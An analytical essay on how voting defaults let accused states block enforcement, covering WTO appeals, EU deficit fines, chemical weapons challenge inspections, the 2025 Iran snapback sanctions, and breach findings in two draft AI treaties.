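Consent in advance matters because agreement is much harder to reach once one side expects to lose. The EU and Türkiye still agreed to arbitrate appeals in two disputes in 2022, although Türkiye was not in the MPIA. The EU had complained about Turkish rules on medicines, and Türkiye about European limits on steel imports. They linked the choice of arbitrators in the two cases, and each gave up its ability to block a ruling against it by appealing into the void in return for a binding ruling on its own complaint. Two states with only one dispute between them cannot make this exchange.

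### Accepting a report, or postponing it

A losing state can also choose not to appeal. In the two years to March 2026, WTO members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. Once a report is adopted, the rest of the procedure still works, even against the United States. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that in late 2025 members authorised the EU to impose countermeasures on the United States in a dispute over olives. Okonjo-Iweala cites the continuing use of panels and negotiations to reject the "myth" that the system is not functioning. She is right that it functions for states that choose to accept rulings, but the GATT system also functioned for such states.

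In other cases the two sides have asked for more time. A panel report on Turkish measures on electric vehicles came out on 28 July 2026. China and Türkiye are negotiating over the measures, and at their joint request the Dispute Settlement Body agreed in November to delay considering the report until 17 December, well past the usual 60 days.

India and Taiwan made a similar request in April 2026 over Indian tariffs on technology goods. Under the draft decision, as the United States described it, the members would consider the report later by negative consensus "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first". Such a delay preserves both the complainant's right to automatic adoption and the accused state's right to appeal into the void. The complainant therefore negotiates knowing that the accused state can block the report at any time.

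### Where the veto came back

The United States defeated the automatic adoption of WTO rulings by blocking the appointment of judges, an earlier step that still needed consensus. In the OSCE, states regain the veto at a later step, when the Permanent Council decides whether to act on an expert report.

A veto over appointments could block the adoption of a report only because members had to wait for the appeal to end, and because a seat stays empty when they fail to agree. A different default at either point would have prevented the problem. The Understanding could have kept judges in office until the members chose successors, or let the Director-General fill seats after a deadline, as he or she already does for panellists. It could also have said that a panel report takes effect if nobody decides the appeal within 90 days. The United States could still have refused to approve new judges,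 but this would not have blocked rulings against it.

These solutions have drawbacks. Letting judges stay on indefinitely would have made the American complaint about judicial overreach worse, and an unreviewed panel report may contain serious mistakes. None of them would have made the United States comply. Naidu notes that most developing countries buy too little from large economies for retaliation to hurt, so an adopted ruling in their favour may not change much.

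The members can now adopt such changes only by consensus. In June 2022 they set a 2024 deadline for restoring a fully working system, and missed it. Talks led by Marco Molina ended in February 2024 when Guatemala reportedly dismissed him from his post. A second round under Usha Dwarka-Canabady made some progress but reached no agreement. According to Trade β Blog, members have moved closer only on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and no movement on any part of dispute settlement has been reported since December 2024.

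The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 spent a day on WTO reform without a meaningful outcome. Afterwards the members launched a new round of reform talks but left dispute settlement to the Dispute Settlement Body. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, restarted discussions on 23 June. The EU said that day that the work should resume "when the conditions are ripe", according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026). African governments want a full two-stage system restored. In December 2025, Brazil had suggested a smaller first step, in which members would make a political commitment not to appeal into the void.

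Patriota has since held information sessions, including one on 27 October that covered making panel reports final. Making them final would stop losing states from blocking rulings by appealing into the void, because it would remove the right to appeal. But governments accepted automatic adoption in 1994 partly because they could appeal against a bad report, and the EU still insists on an appeal stage.

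## Rules that need a majority to stop a step: EU deficit penalties and chemical weapons inspections

A reverse majority is a milder rule than the WTO's negative consensus because a stated majority of members can stop the proposal. The European Union uses this rule to fine euro-area states for excessive deficits, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention use it for inspections of suspected sites.

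### France and Germany in November 2003

EU states are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) explains that this matters most among states that share a currency, because all of them may bear the consequences when one borrows heavily. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which governments adopted mainly on Germany's initiative, set deadlines for each step towards a fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the figures and recommends each step, but the ministers in the Council decide.

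The Council found that Germany had an excessive deficit in January 2003 and that France had one in June. That autumn the Commission recommended that the Council find that each government had not done enough to reduce its deficit, and then give it formal notice to do so, the last stage before sanctions. Under the treaty article at issue in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004), both steps needed two-thirds of the Council's weighted votes, not counting those of the accused state. France and Germany therefore could not veto the steps against themselves, but a step would fail if the other ministers did not reach that majority.

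The ministers voted on 25 November, after talks that had lasted until 4:30 that morning. A US diplomatic cable, which the New Zealand news site Scoop published as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, lists the states on each side. The briefing *Voorbereiding eurogroep* gives the weight of each state's vote. Together they produce these totals for France:

| Proposal on France | Who could vote | Votes in favour | Votes needed |
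|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of no effective action | All other EU states (77 votes) | 37 | 52 |
| Formal notice | Other euro-area states (60 votes) | 30 | 40 |
| Softer conclusions, with no notice | Other euro-area states (60 votes) | 40 | 40 |

The votes on Germany went the same way, with France taking Germany's place among the opponents. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, much as Poland and Hungary later could. According to the cable, German officials were privately irritated by France's disdain for the Pact, but Germany supported France anyway.

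France and Germany could not have blocked the proposals alone, since stopping the finding against France took 26 of the 77 votes and Germany had only ten. They needed support from governments that expected to be in the same position soon. Italy's deficit was likely to reach about 3% the following year, and the cable attributes Italy's support to self-interest. Dutzler and Hable likewise blame the failure on "the mutual backing of the accused and prospective deficit delinquents".

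German officials said in their defence that they had taken the measures the Council asked for, as the Commission had confirmed in May, and that the deficit had grown since then because of lower inflation and revised statistics. They saw a formal notice as punishment for "doing the right thing". The two sides were also close on substance. The softer conclusions still told both countries to get their deficits below 3% by 2005, as the Commission wanted, but asked each for a slightly smaller cut in 2004. The majority mainly refused to take the step that would have brought sanctions closer.

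The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice. According to the *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the judges annulled the softer conclusions because the ministers had changed their earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the judges could not annul the failed votes, because without the required majority the Council had not taken any decision, even an implied one. Dutzler and Hable note that the judges also observed that EU law did not set a period after which a decision would arise by default. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

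### A fine that stands unless governments reject it

In 2011 the EU set such a period for fines. The immediate reason was the sovereign debt crisis, according to the European Parliament's *Economic governance* (2011), but the votes of 2003 were probably part of the background. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) refers to unspecified "mistakes made during the first decade" of monetary union. It also calls for a limited role for the Council in decisions on sanctions, which would make sense if lawmakers remembered how France and Germany had escaped.

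Under Article 6, the Council must decide that a euro-area state has not taken effective action to correct its deficit. The Commission then has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of the state's GDP. The fine counts as adopted unless the Council rejects the recommendation by a qualified majority within ten days. The Council can also amend it by the same majority. The regulation applies the same ten-day rule to deposits that the Commission can recommend at earlier stages.

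Only euro-area governments vote, and the accused state's vote does not count. As under Article 7, a qualified majority is 72% of the states, with 65% of their population. In 2016, when the euro area had 19 members, at least 13 of the other 18 would therefore have had to vote against a fine to stop it.

A rule like this could have changed the vote on formal notice in 2003. Seven of the eleven euro-area states that could vote on France supported the softer conclusions. They had exactly the two-thirds of weighted votes they needed, but rejecting the notice would have required at least 72% of the eleven states, or eight, so they would have been one state short.

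The 2011 rule makes the fine close to automatic. However, it leaves the preceding finding of no effective action to an ordinary vote, and the Council never made that finding against France or Germany. Euro-area governments partly closed this gap in 2012 by signing the Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty in which they promised to support the Commission's recommendations in deficit cases unless a qualified majority of them was opposed.

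*The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'*, a law journal article, considers whether the rule is compatible with the EU treaties. This is open to doubt because the treaty provides for sanctions by a majority in favour, and the 2011 regulation reversed this through ordinary legislation. But ordinary legislation also let the EU make the change without every member state agreeing to a new treaty, an option WTO members do not have.

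### Spain and Portugal, fined nothing

In 2016, sanctions could have followed for the first time since the EU tightened the rules, according to Transparency International EU's *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules*. Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1% of GDP and Portugal's was 4.4%. On 12 July the Council decided that neither country had taken effective action, and the Council of the European Union (2016) noted that Spain had even relaxed its fiscal policy in 2015. The full fines would have been €2.16 billion for Spain and €359 million for Portugal.

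The Council's decision legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine, as the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) acknowledges. But the regulation allows the Commission to recommend reducing or cancelling the fine because of "exceptional economic circumstances" or in response to a "reasoned request" from the accused state. The rules define exceptional economic circumstances narrowly, as a severe downturn or an unusual event outside the government's control. The regulation does not specify what would make a reasoned request good enough.

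Spain sent its request the day after the Council's decision, and Portugal followed five days later. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2016) found no exceptional circumstances, because the Spanish economy had grown by 3.2% in 2015. It also rejected much of Spain's case. Spain blamed low inflation for part of its deficit, but the Commission answered that stronger growth had largely offset the effect. Spain had made no cumulative budgetary effort between 2013 and 2015, even on a second measure that was likely to overstate its effort when inflation was low. The Council had recommended a cumulative effort of 3% of GDP.

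The European Commission was also unpersuaded by Portugal's claim that a fine would make its deficit harder to correct. In its *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Portugal* (2016), it replied that a fine of 0.2% of GDP was too small to prevent the correction.

On 27 July the Commission nevertheless recommended cancelling both fines. It cited Spain's earlier reforms, difficult economic conditions and promised savings. For Portugal, it cited the cuts the country had made under its bailout and its commitments for 2016 and 2017. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal* (2016) calls the announcement somewhat surprising, because the Commission and the member states had seemed to be moving towards "symbolic" sanctions.

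The ministers accepted the recommendation in August by deciding "not to reverse" it, according to a Council press release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). The title of the resulting document, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), describes a decision "on imposing a fine on Portugal", but its first article cancels the fine. Its reasoning follows the Commission's text almost word for word.

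Bion (2016) reports in *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* that Peter Kažimír, who chaired the ministers, saw no desire among governments to overturn the Commission's recommendation. Any government that wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend it. The reverse majority rule therefore protected a recommendation of no fine, as it would have protected a recommendation of a €2 billion fine.

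The 2011 rule moved the discretion over fines from the ministers to the Commission, which writes the recommendation. In 2003 the governments had refused to act when the Commission wanted to, but in 2016 the Commission itself decided to be lenient, and the governments only had to let its recommendation stand.

There was a good case against fining Spain €2 billion three years after its unemployment had reached 26%, and the governments might well have let it off under the old rules too. But a government facing a fine now has a strong reason to lobby the Commission, which has to work with that government on many other matters. A WTO panel is harder to influence this way because it serves for one case and cannot excuse a breach.

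When the EU rewrote its fiscal rules in 2024, it had never fined a state for its deficit, and it seems not to have done so since. But it has fined governments for manipulating the statistics. The Commission opened an investigation into Spanish figures in July 2014, according to a document listed in Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, and the Council fined Spain about €19 million in 2015.

That fine was less than 1% of the one Spain escaped a year later, but it needed an ordinary majority in favour. The statistics rules also separate the facts from the penalty more carefully. The Commission must hear the accused state before it proposes anything, and the Court of Justice can annul, reduce or increase the fine. The EU has collected this fine, which governments had to vote for, but no state has ever paid the nearly automatic deficit fine. The vote was probably easier because the sum was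 small and the question was only whether officials had misreported figures.

### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. Under Article IX, any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. Some drafters of AI treaties have since borrowed the idea of challenge inspections.

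The complainant sends its request to the Executive Council, made up of 41 of the parties, and to the Director-General of the organisation that carries out inspections. If the request is in order, the Director-General starts preparing at once and must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council may discuss the request, but its discussions may not delay the inspectors.

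The Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority of all its members (31 of 41), within 12 hours of receiving the request. Those members must find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention, so doubts about whether the accusation is true are not enough.

Neither the complainant nor the accused state may take part in this decision. The threshold remains 31 even if both have seats on the Council, so 31 of the other 39 members would then have to vote against the inspection to stop it. Nine members could ensure it goes ahead by voting for it, abstaining or failing to get instructions from their capitals in time. A nervous government that wanted to protect the accused state would have to vote openly against the inspection, together with 30 others, whereas under consensus-minus-one its objection alone would be enough.

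The complainant alone writes the request, and no independent panel reviews it at this stage. The Council's power to stop a request makes up for this. The other members can stop a request by a three-quarters majority if they consider it an abuse. They can let doubtful requests proceed, because the inspection only gathers facts.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, is more cautious and requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an on-site inspection. Twenty-two members can therefore prevent one by abstaining or staying away, whereas 22 abstentions would guarantee that a chemical weapons inspection went ahead. However, once an inspection under the treaty has begun, it continues after an initial period of up to 25 days unless a majority of the Council's members votes to end it.

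One possible justification for the stricter rule is that the Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, so its members would usually have some independent evidence to vote on. A state that suspects a hidden chemical laboratory may have no comparable evidence. But the 30-vote rule still gives the accused state time to lobby, and governments that only want to avoid a quarrel end up helping it.

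### Why states have not used it

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force. An optimistic explanation is that the threat of one deters violations, and that states can settle most suspicions without one. Article IX encourages them to try consultation first, and a party that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They received no explanation they accepted, but none of them requested a challenge inspection.

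The Navalny case suggests that deterrence and consultation are not the whole explanation, since those states still had serious suspicions when they stopped. Inspectors can only visit a place, so a complainant gains little from the procedure if it does not know where to send them. The complainant must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services obtained it.

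If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that it has been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The Executive Council must then consider whether the complainant abused its right to an inspection, and may make it bear some of the cost. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the complainant's own sites. These risks may deter a government that would easily win the vote.

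It is hard to say how much each explanation matters, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Long disuse may also have made the procedure harder to start, because the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation, whereas a WTO complaint is routine.

### What the inspectors' report does not decide

An accused state cannot veto the inspection, but it keeps some control once the inspectors arrive. It must give them access to the requested site, though it may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the convention. It can also propose alternatives to full access and refuse to admit an observer from the state that requested the inspection. The inspectors record any such refusal, and their final report must assess how well the accused state cooperated.

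The Director-General sends the report to every party to the convention. It contains facts but no finding of breach. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred, and both the complainant and the accused state may take part.

At this stage the default is again inaction. The Council normally decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, so a finding needs 28 of the 41 votes. An accused state could escape a finding if 14 members voted against it or abstained, although it would have needed 31 votes to keep the inspectors out. If the Council wants action, it can make recommendations to the conference of all the parties, which decides on measures against the state.

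## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, which no veto could stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state's accusation can send inspectors to a suspected site but cannot bring about a penalty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by allowing one state's accusation to bring back UN sanctions after 30 days. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. Russia and China opposed it, but their Security Council vetoes could not keep the sanctions from returning.

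The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed from 2006 onwards. Iran negotiated it with the E3, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorses the deal and sets out how the sanctions end and can return. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously (UN Press, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

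### How the procedure reverses the veto

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A single permanent member can therefore protect an accused state from UN sanctions. If reimposing sanctions on Iran had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

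Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 avoid this by changing what the Council votes on. A state participating in the deal starts the procedure by notifying the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must. If the Council does not adopt it, the six old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complainant can end the process before then by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

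Iran's supporters need nine votes and no veto to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions off. A Russian veto would not help them, because Russia wants the resolution to pass. If France or Britain vetoes it, the sanctions return. Under paragraph 12, they return "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", but a complainant with a permanent seat could veto that decision too.

A complainant with a permanent seat is about as secure as the winner of a WTO case under negative consensus. Germany has no permanent seat, so if it had complained alone, it would have needed a permanent member to veto the resolution to keep sanctions lifted, or at least seven Council members not to vote for it.

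Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran, but within limits. The procedure could restore only sanctions the Council had already adopted, with both countries voting in favour. The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had signed in the meantime. Resolution 2231 would also expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the sanctions had returned by then. Iran accepted the same procedure in the deal itself, but stated that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments.

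### The American attempt of 2020

The United States tried to use snapback first. President Trump had withdrawn from the deal in 2018, and in August 2020 his administration notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected. They argued that only a participant in the deal could start the procedure, and that the United States was no longer one.

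In a legal paper that the UN (2020) circulated, the United States replied that Resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to start snapback. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States as a participant. The United States argued that its withdrawal affected only a non-binding political arrangement and could not alter a Council resolution.

The other members' reading is more natural, because a state that has announced the end of its participation is hardly a participant. The list names the United States, and the resolution does not provide for removing anyone from it. But on the US reading, a state could drop all its obligations under the deal and still punish Iran for breaking the deal.

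The Council's president, from Indonesia, declined to act because the members disagreed, and nobody put a resolution to the vote. The United States said the sanctions were back anyway, because 30 days had passed without a resolution. Paragraph 12 would have supported that conclusion if the notice had been valid. But the Secretary-General said he could not act while it was uncertain whether the process had begun. Almost every other government ignored the American announcement, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The sanctions were supposed to return automatically, but other governments and UN officials first had to accept that the state giving notice had the right to do so.

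### Two votes in September 2025

The E3 had never left the deal, and they had strong evidence that Iran had breached it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. According to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran had since enriched uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%, and accumulated nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile of 202.8 kilograms. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the inspectors lost access to them.

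The E3 sent their notice on 28 August. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. Russia said the agreement covered every Iranian facility, including the bombed ones, but the French ambassador complained that Iran would not take specific steps or disclose the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

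On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had tabled as the Council's president. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes and got four, as Mishra notes in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

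A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The proposal failed on 26 September, again with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that Slovenia, which voted against, called the attack on Iran's nuclear facilities unacceptable but wanted precise conditions for any extension. Sierra Leone, which also voted against, objected that the text did not require Iran to take concrete steps by fixed dates. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September.

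The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* describes snapback as a procedure in which a permanent member vetoes the continued lifting of sanctions. In 2025 the complainants had enough support that they didn't need a veto, but the reversed default still mattered. Under the ordinary rule, the same nine members would at best have had just enough votes for a new sanctions resolution, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

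### Objections to the notice

Iran, Russia and China declared the E3's notice void, arguing in part that the E3 had broken the deal themselves and so could not enforce it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused the E3 of imposing illegal unilateral sanctions on Iran. China put more of the blame on the United States, whose withdrawal had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and, in China's view, left it "no choice but to scale back its compliance".

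The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, answered that a notice from a participant was "all that is required". At a meeting in March 2026, France later denied that it had ever violated its obligations, according to UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

Woodward was right about the text, since paragraph 11 does not make the complainant's own good conduct a condition. But the objection also affects whether Iran was in breach. The deal allowed a participant to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if a complaint about another's significant non-performance remained unresolved. Iran could therefore present its enrichment as a lawful response to the American withdrawal, and its ambassador told the Council that it had not breached the deal. This defence may well have been wrong, especially given how far Iran had exceeded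 the limits, but the E3 did not need anyone to rule on it before the sanctions returned.

The other main objection was that the E3 had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. A complaint goes first to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit, for 15 days. Their foreign ministers may then consider it for another 15 days. Either side can also ask for a non-binding opinion from an Advisory Board with three members, one chosen by each side and one independent. The Commission has five more days to consider that opinion. In a letter that the UN (2025) circulated, Russia argued that a participant could go to the Security Council only after this procedure.

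The E3 replied that they had started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day. Russia said the participants had never reached consensus on the referral. Iran said the participants had not all recognised the referral and had never exhausted the procedure.

Russia's point about consensus is weak, because the deal lets a participant refer a complaint alone and requires consensus only to extend the deadlines. Iran has a better point. Under the deal, the notice should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and the E3 were relying on a referral more than five years old. But Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. The E3 probably have the better legal argument, though a new referral in July 2025 would have strengthened it while adding about 35 days to the process.

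Iran, Russia and China also argue that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. This argument depends on the earlier ones, because under paragraph 9 the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned.

No court has decided the dispute, and Russia and China can veto any resolution that would settle it. But they can't keep the sanctions off the Council's agenda that way, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March and June 2026 they tried to block meetings on the restored sanctions and lost both times by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The UN Secretariat also treats the sanctions as in force. It told all member states that the sanctions had returned and put the list of sanctioned people and companies back online, unlike in 2020, when the Secretary-General declined to act.

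### A penalty without a finding

The WTO adopts rulings almost automatically, but an independent panel writes them first. In the Iranian case, the complainants' notice brought the sanctions back, and no independent body had to check it. The resolution does not define "significant non-performance" and requires only that the complainant believe it has occurred. The Council voted on whether the sanctions should stay lifted, not on whether Iran had broken the deal, so a member could vote no because it wanted stricter terms for an extension.

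The IAEA supplied independent evidence. The United Kingdom cited more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation at a 2026 Council meeting, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*. In June 2025, the agency's board, which decides by majority vote, had also declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. But those obligations come from Iran's agreement with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is separate from the nuclear deal, and snapback did not depend on the board's decision. Even with weak evidence, France or the United Kingdom could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

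Iran had to rely on other safeguards. Few states could complain, the penalty was fixed in advance, and the 30 days gave both sides time to settle. A complainant that abused the procedure would have destroyed a deal it had spent years negotiating. These safeguards made a frivolous complaint unlikely, but they provided no way to determine whether a serious one was correct.

The negotiators seem to have regarded snapback as exceptional. Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions, including snapback, should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state. Permanent members might be reluctant to accept such a procedure again after seeing it used.

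### The sanctions returned, but the monitors did not

The restored measures include an arms embargo, a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and penalties for developing ballistic missiles, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. All UN members are legally bound to apply them if their return was valid. The foreign ministers of the G7 (2025) and the EU's foreign policy chief welcomed the return within days, and the EU reimposed its own sanctions. Russia and China do not recognise the UN sanctions.

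What other governments have done is much less clear. The 11 votes in the Council show support for discussing the sanctions, but they don't show that those governments enforce them. Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* describes a symposium at which the United States and its partners sought fuller implementation. Several countries there made commitments and intended to accept American technical help, which suggests that enforcement had been patchy. The effect on Iran is also hard to measure, because the United States had imposed heavy sanctions of its own since 2018, and a new war began in February 2026.

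A UN panel of experts was supposed to investigate violations of the sanctions. Before the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback's success by whether Western governments could recreate this panel. By that test, snapback has failed. Although the sanctions returned by default, the bodies that oversee them still need the Council's agreement to work.

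| What snapback was meant to restore | What happens if members disagree | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions | They return and stay in force | In force, according to the Secretariat and most of the Council |
| The sanctions committee | It continues to exist, but has no chair | Unable to work |
| The experts on the panel | Their posts stay empty | None appointed |
| The panel's mandate | It expires | Ended by a double veto |

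The committee includes all 15 Council members and has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so Russia and China had no renewal to veto. They could still stop its work. By September 2026 the Council had not agreed on that year's chairs for any of its committees. Pakistan had suggested dealing with the Iran committee separately so that the others could proceed.

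Members choose the panel's experts by consensus. The UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April 2026, but Russia and China rejected them, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The panel therefore had no experts for its whole year. Its mandate also had to be renewed by resolution, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal on 17 September 2026, although 11 members supported it (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

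The American envoy, Jennifer Locetta, said the panel of experts would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. The United Kingdom accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. If these accusations are true, Russia was protecting itself as well as Iran. Russia's stated reason was that the panel had no legal basis because the sanctions had never returned.

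Liberia had proposed in June that the Secretariat temporarily report on the sanctions, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Resolution 2231 could have provided for something similar from the start by letting the Secretary-General appoint the experts and keeping the panel's mandate in force for as long as the sanctions lasted. Russia and China would then have needed a new resolution to close the panel, and the E3 and the United States could have blocked that resolution.

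### Iran and the inspectors

Resolution 2231 noted Iran's warning that it might stop meeting its commitments if the sanctions returned. After they returned, Iran still allowed the IAEA some access. Iran's foreign ministry said in November 2025 that inspectors had visited several sites the previous week, including a research reactor in Tehran, though they could not enter the bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

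Access remained very limited in 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but the IAEA reported in November that they had not reached the other facilities. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It did not know what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

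On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he suspected the agency of wanting to assess how well American weapons had worked. The sanctions did not get the inspectors back in. It is hard to say how much difference they made, because Iran had restricted inspections years before snapback and the bombing gave it another reason to do so.

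The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to comply with its inspection obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Snapback restored the old sanctions but did not provide for further ones, so Russia or China can veto any new measures. On 18 November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that without information or access he could not report on whether Iran was carrying out the Council's resolutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

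## Who can block a finding in two draft AI treaties

No binding international agreement on AI seems to have a body that can find an AI-developing state in breach. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. But if two of them disagree about whether one has complied, they have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful procedure. The accused state must therefore consent to any procedure that could end in a ruling.

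The United States and China have agreed on much less. In November 2024 they committed to keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither arrangement limits which AI systems either state may train. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive rules.

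Also in September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union went further and called on the UN to consider a body that could set standards for AI and verify compliance. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column in The Tribune, notes that the United States and China did not sign the call.

Two published draft AI treaties set out who would decide whether a state had broken them. Both have links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Both would ban the largest training runs, but they treat the accused state's veto very differently.

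### Fifteen seats and a majority vote

The first draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It comes with a warning that the drafters are not well versed in international law and mean it as an illustration.

Under *Article III* of this book's draft treaty, a 15-member Executive Council makes most decisions, and each member has one vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. The other ten seats go to states elected for two-year terms. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the council, or eight votes. Article III has no special rule for findings of breach, so they need a majority under its general rule for all other decisions.

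If China suspects the United States of training a prohibited model in a hidden data centre, China needs seven other members to vote with it for an inspection. The draft does not bar the accused state from voting, so the United States can vote against the inspection, but it needs seven other members to oppose or abstain to block it.

The number of votes needed for a finding is less certain. Under one passage of the draft, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes, counting only members "present and voting". That passage may apply only to changes in technical rules. If it also covers findings, six votes could be enough at a ten-member meeting, the smallest the draft allows.

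The United States could still obstruct an inspection in one way, by refusing to approve any inspectors. *Article X* obliges it to open the site within 24 hours, but the accused state and the complainant must both approve the inspectors. The treaty's agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if states had to approve names in advance and could not withdraw approval later. As drafted, the treaty has no remedy against a state that approves nobody. The WTO avoids this by letting its Director-General appoint panellists when the parties disagree.

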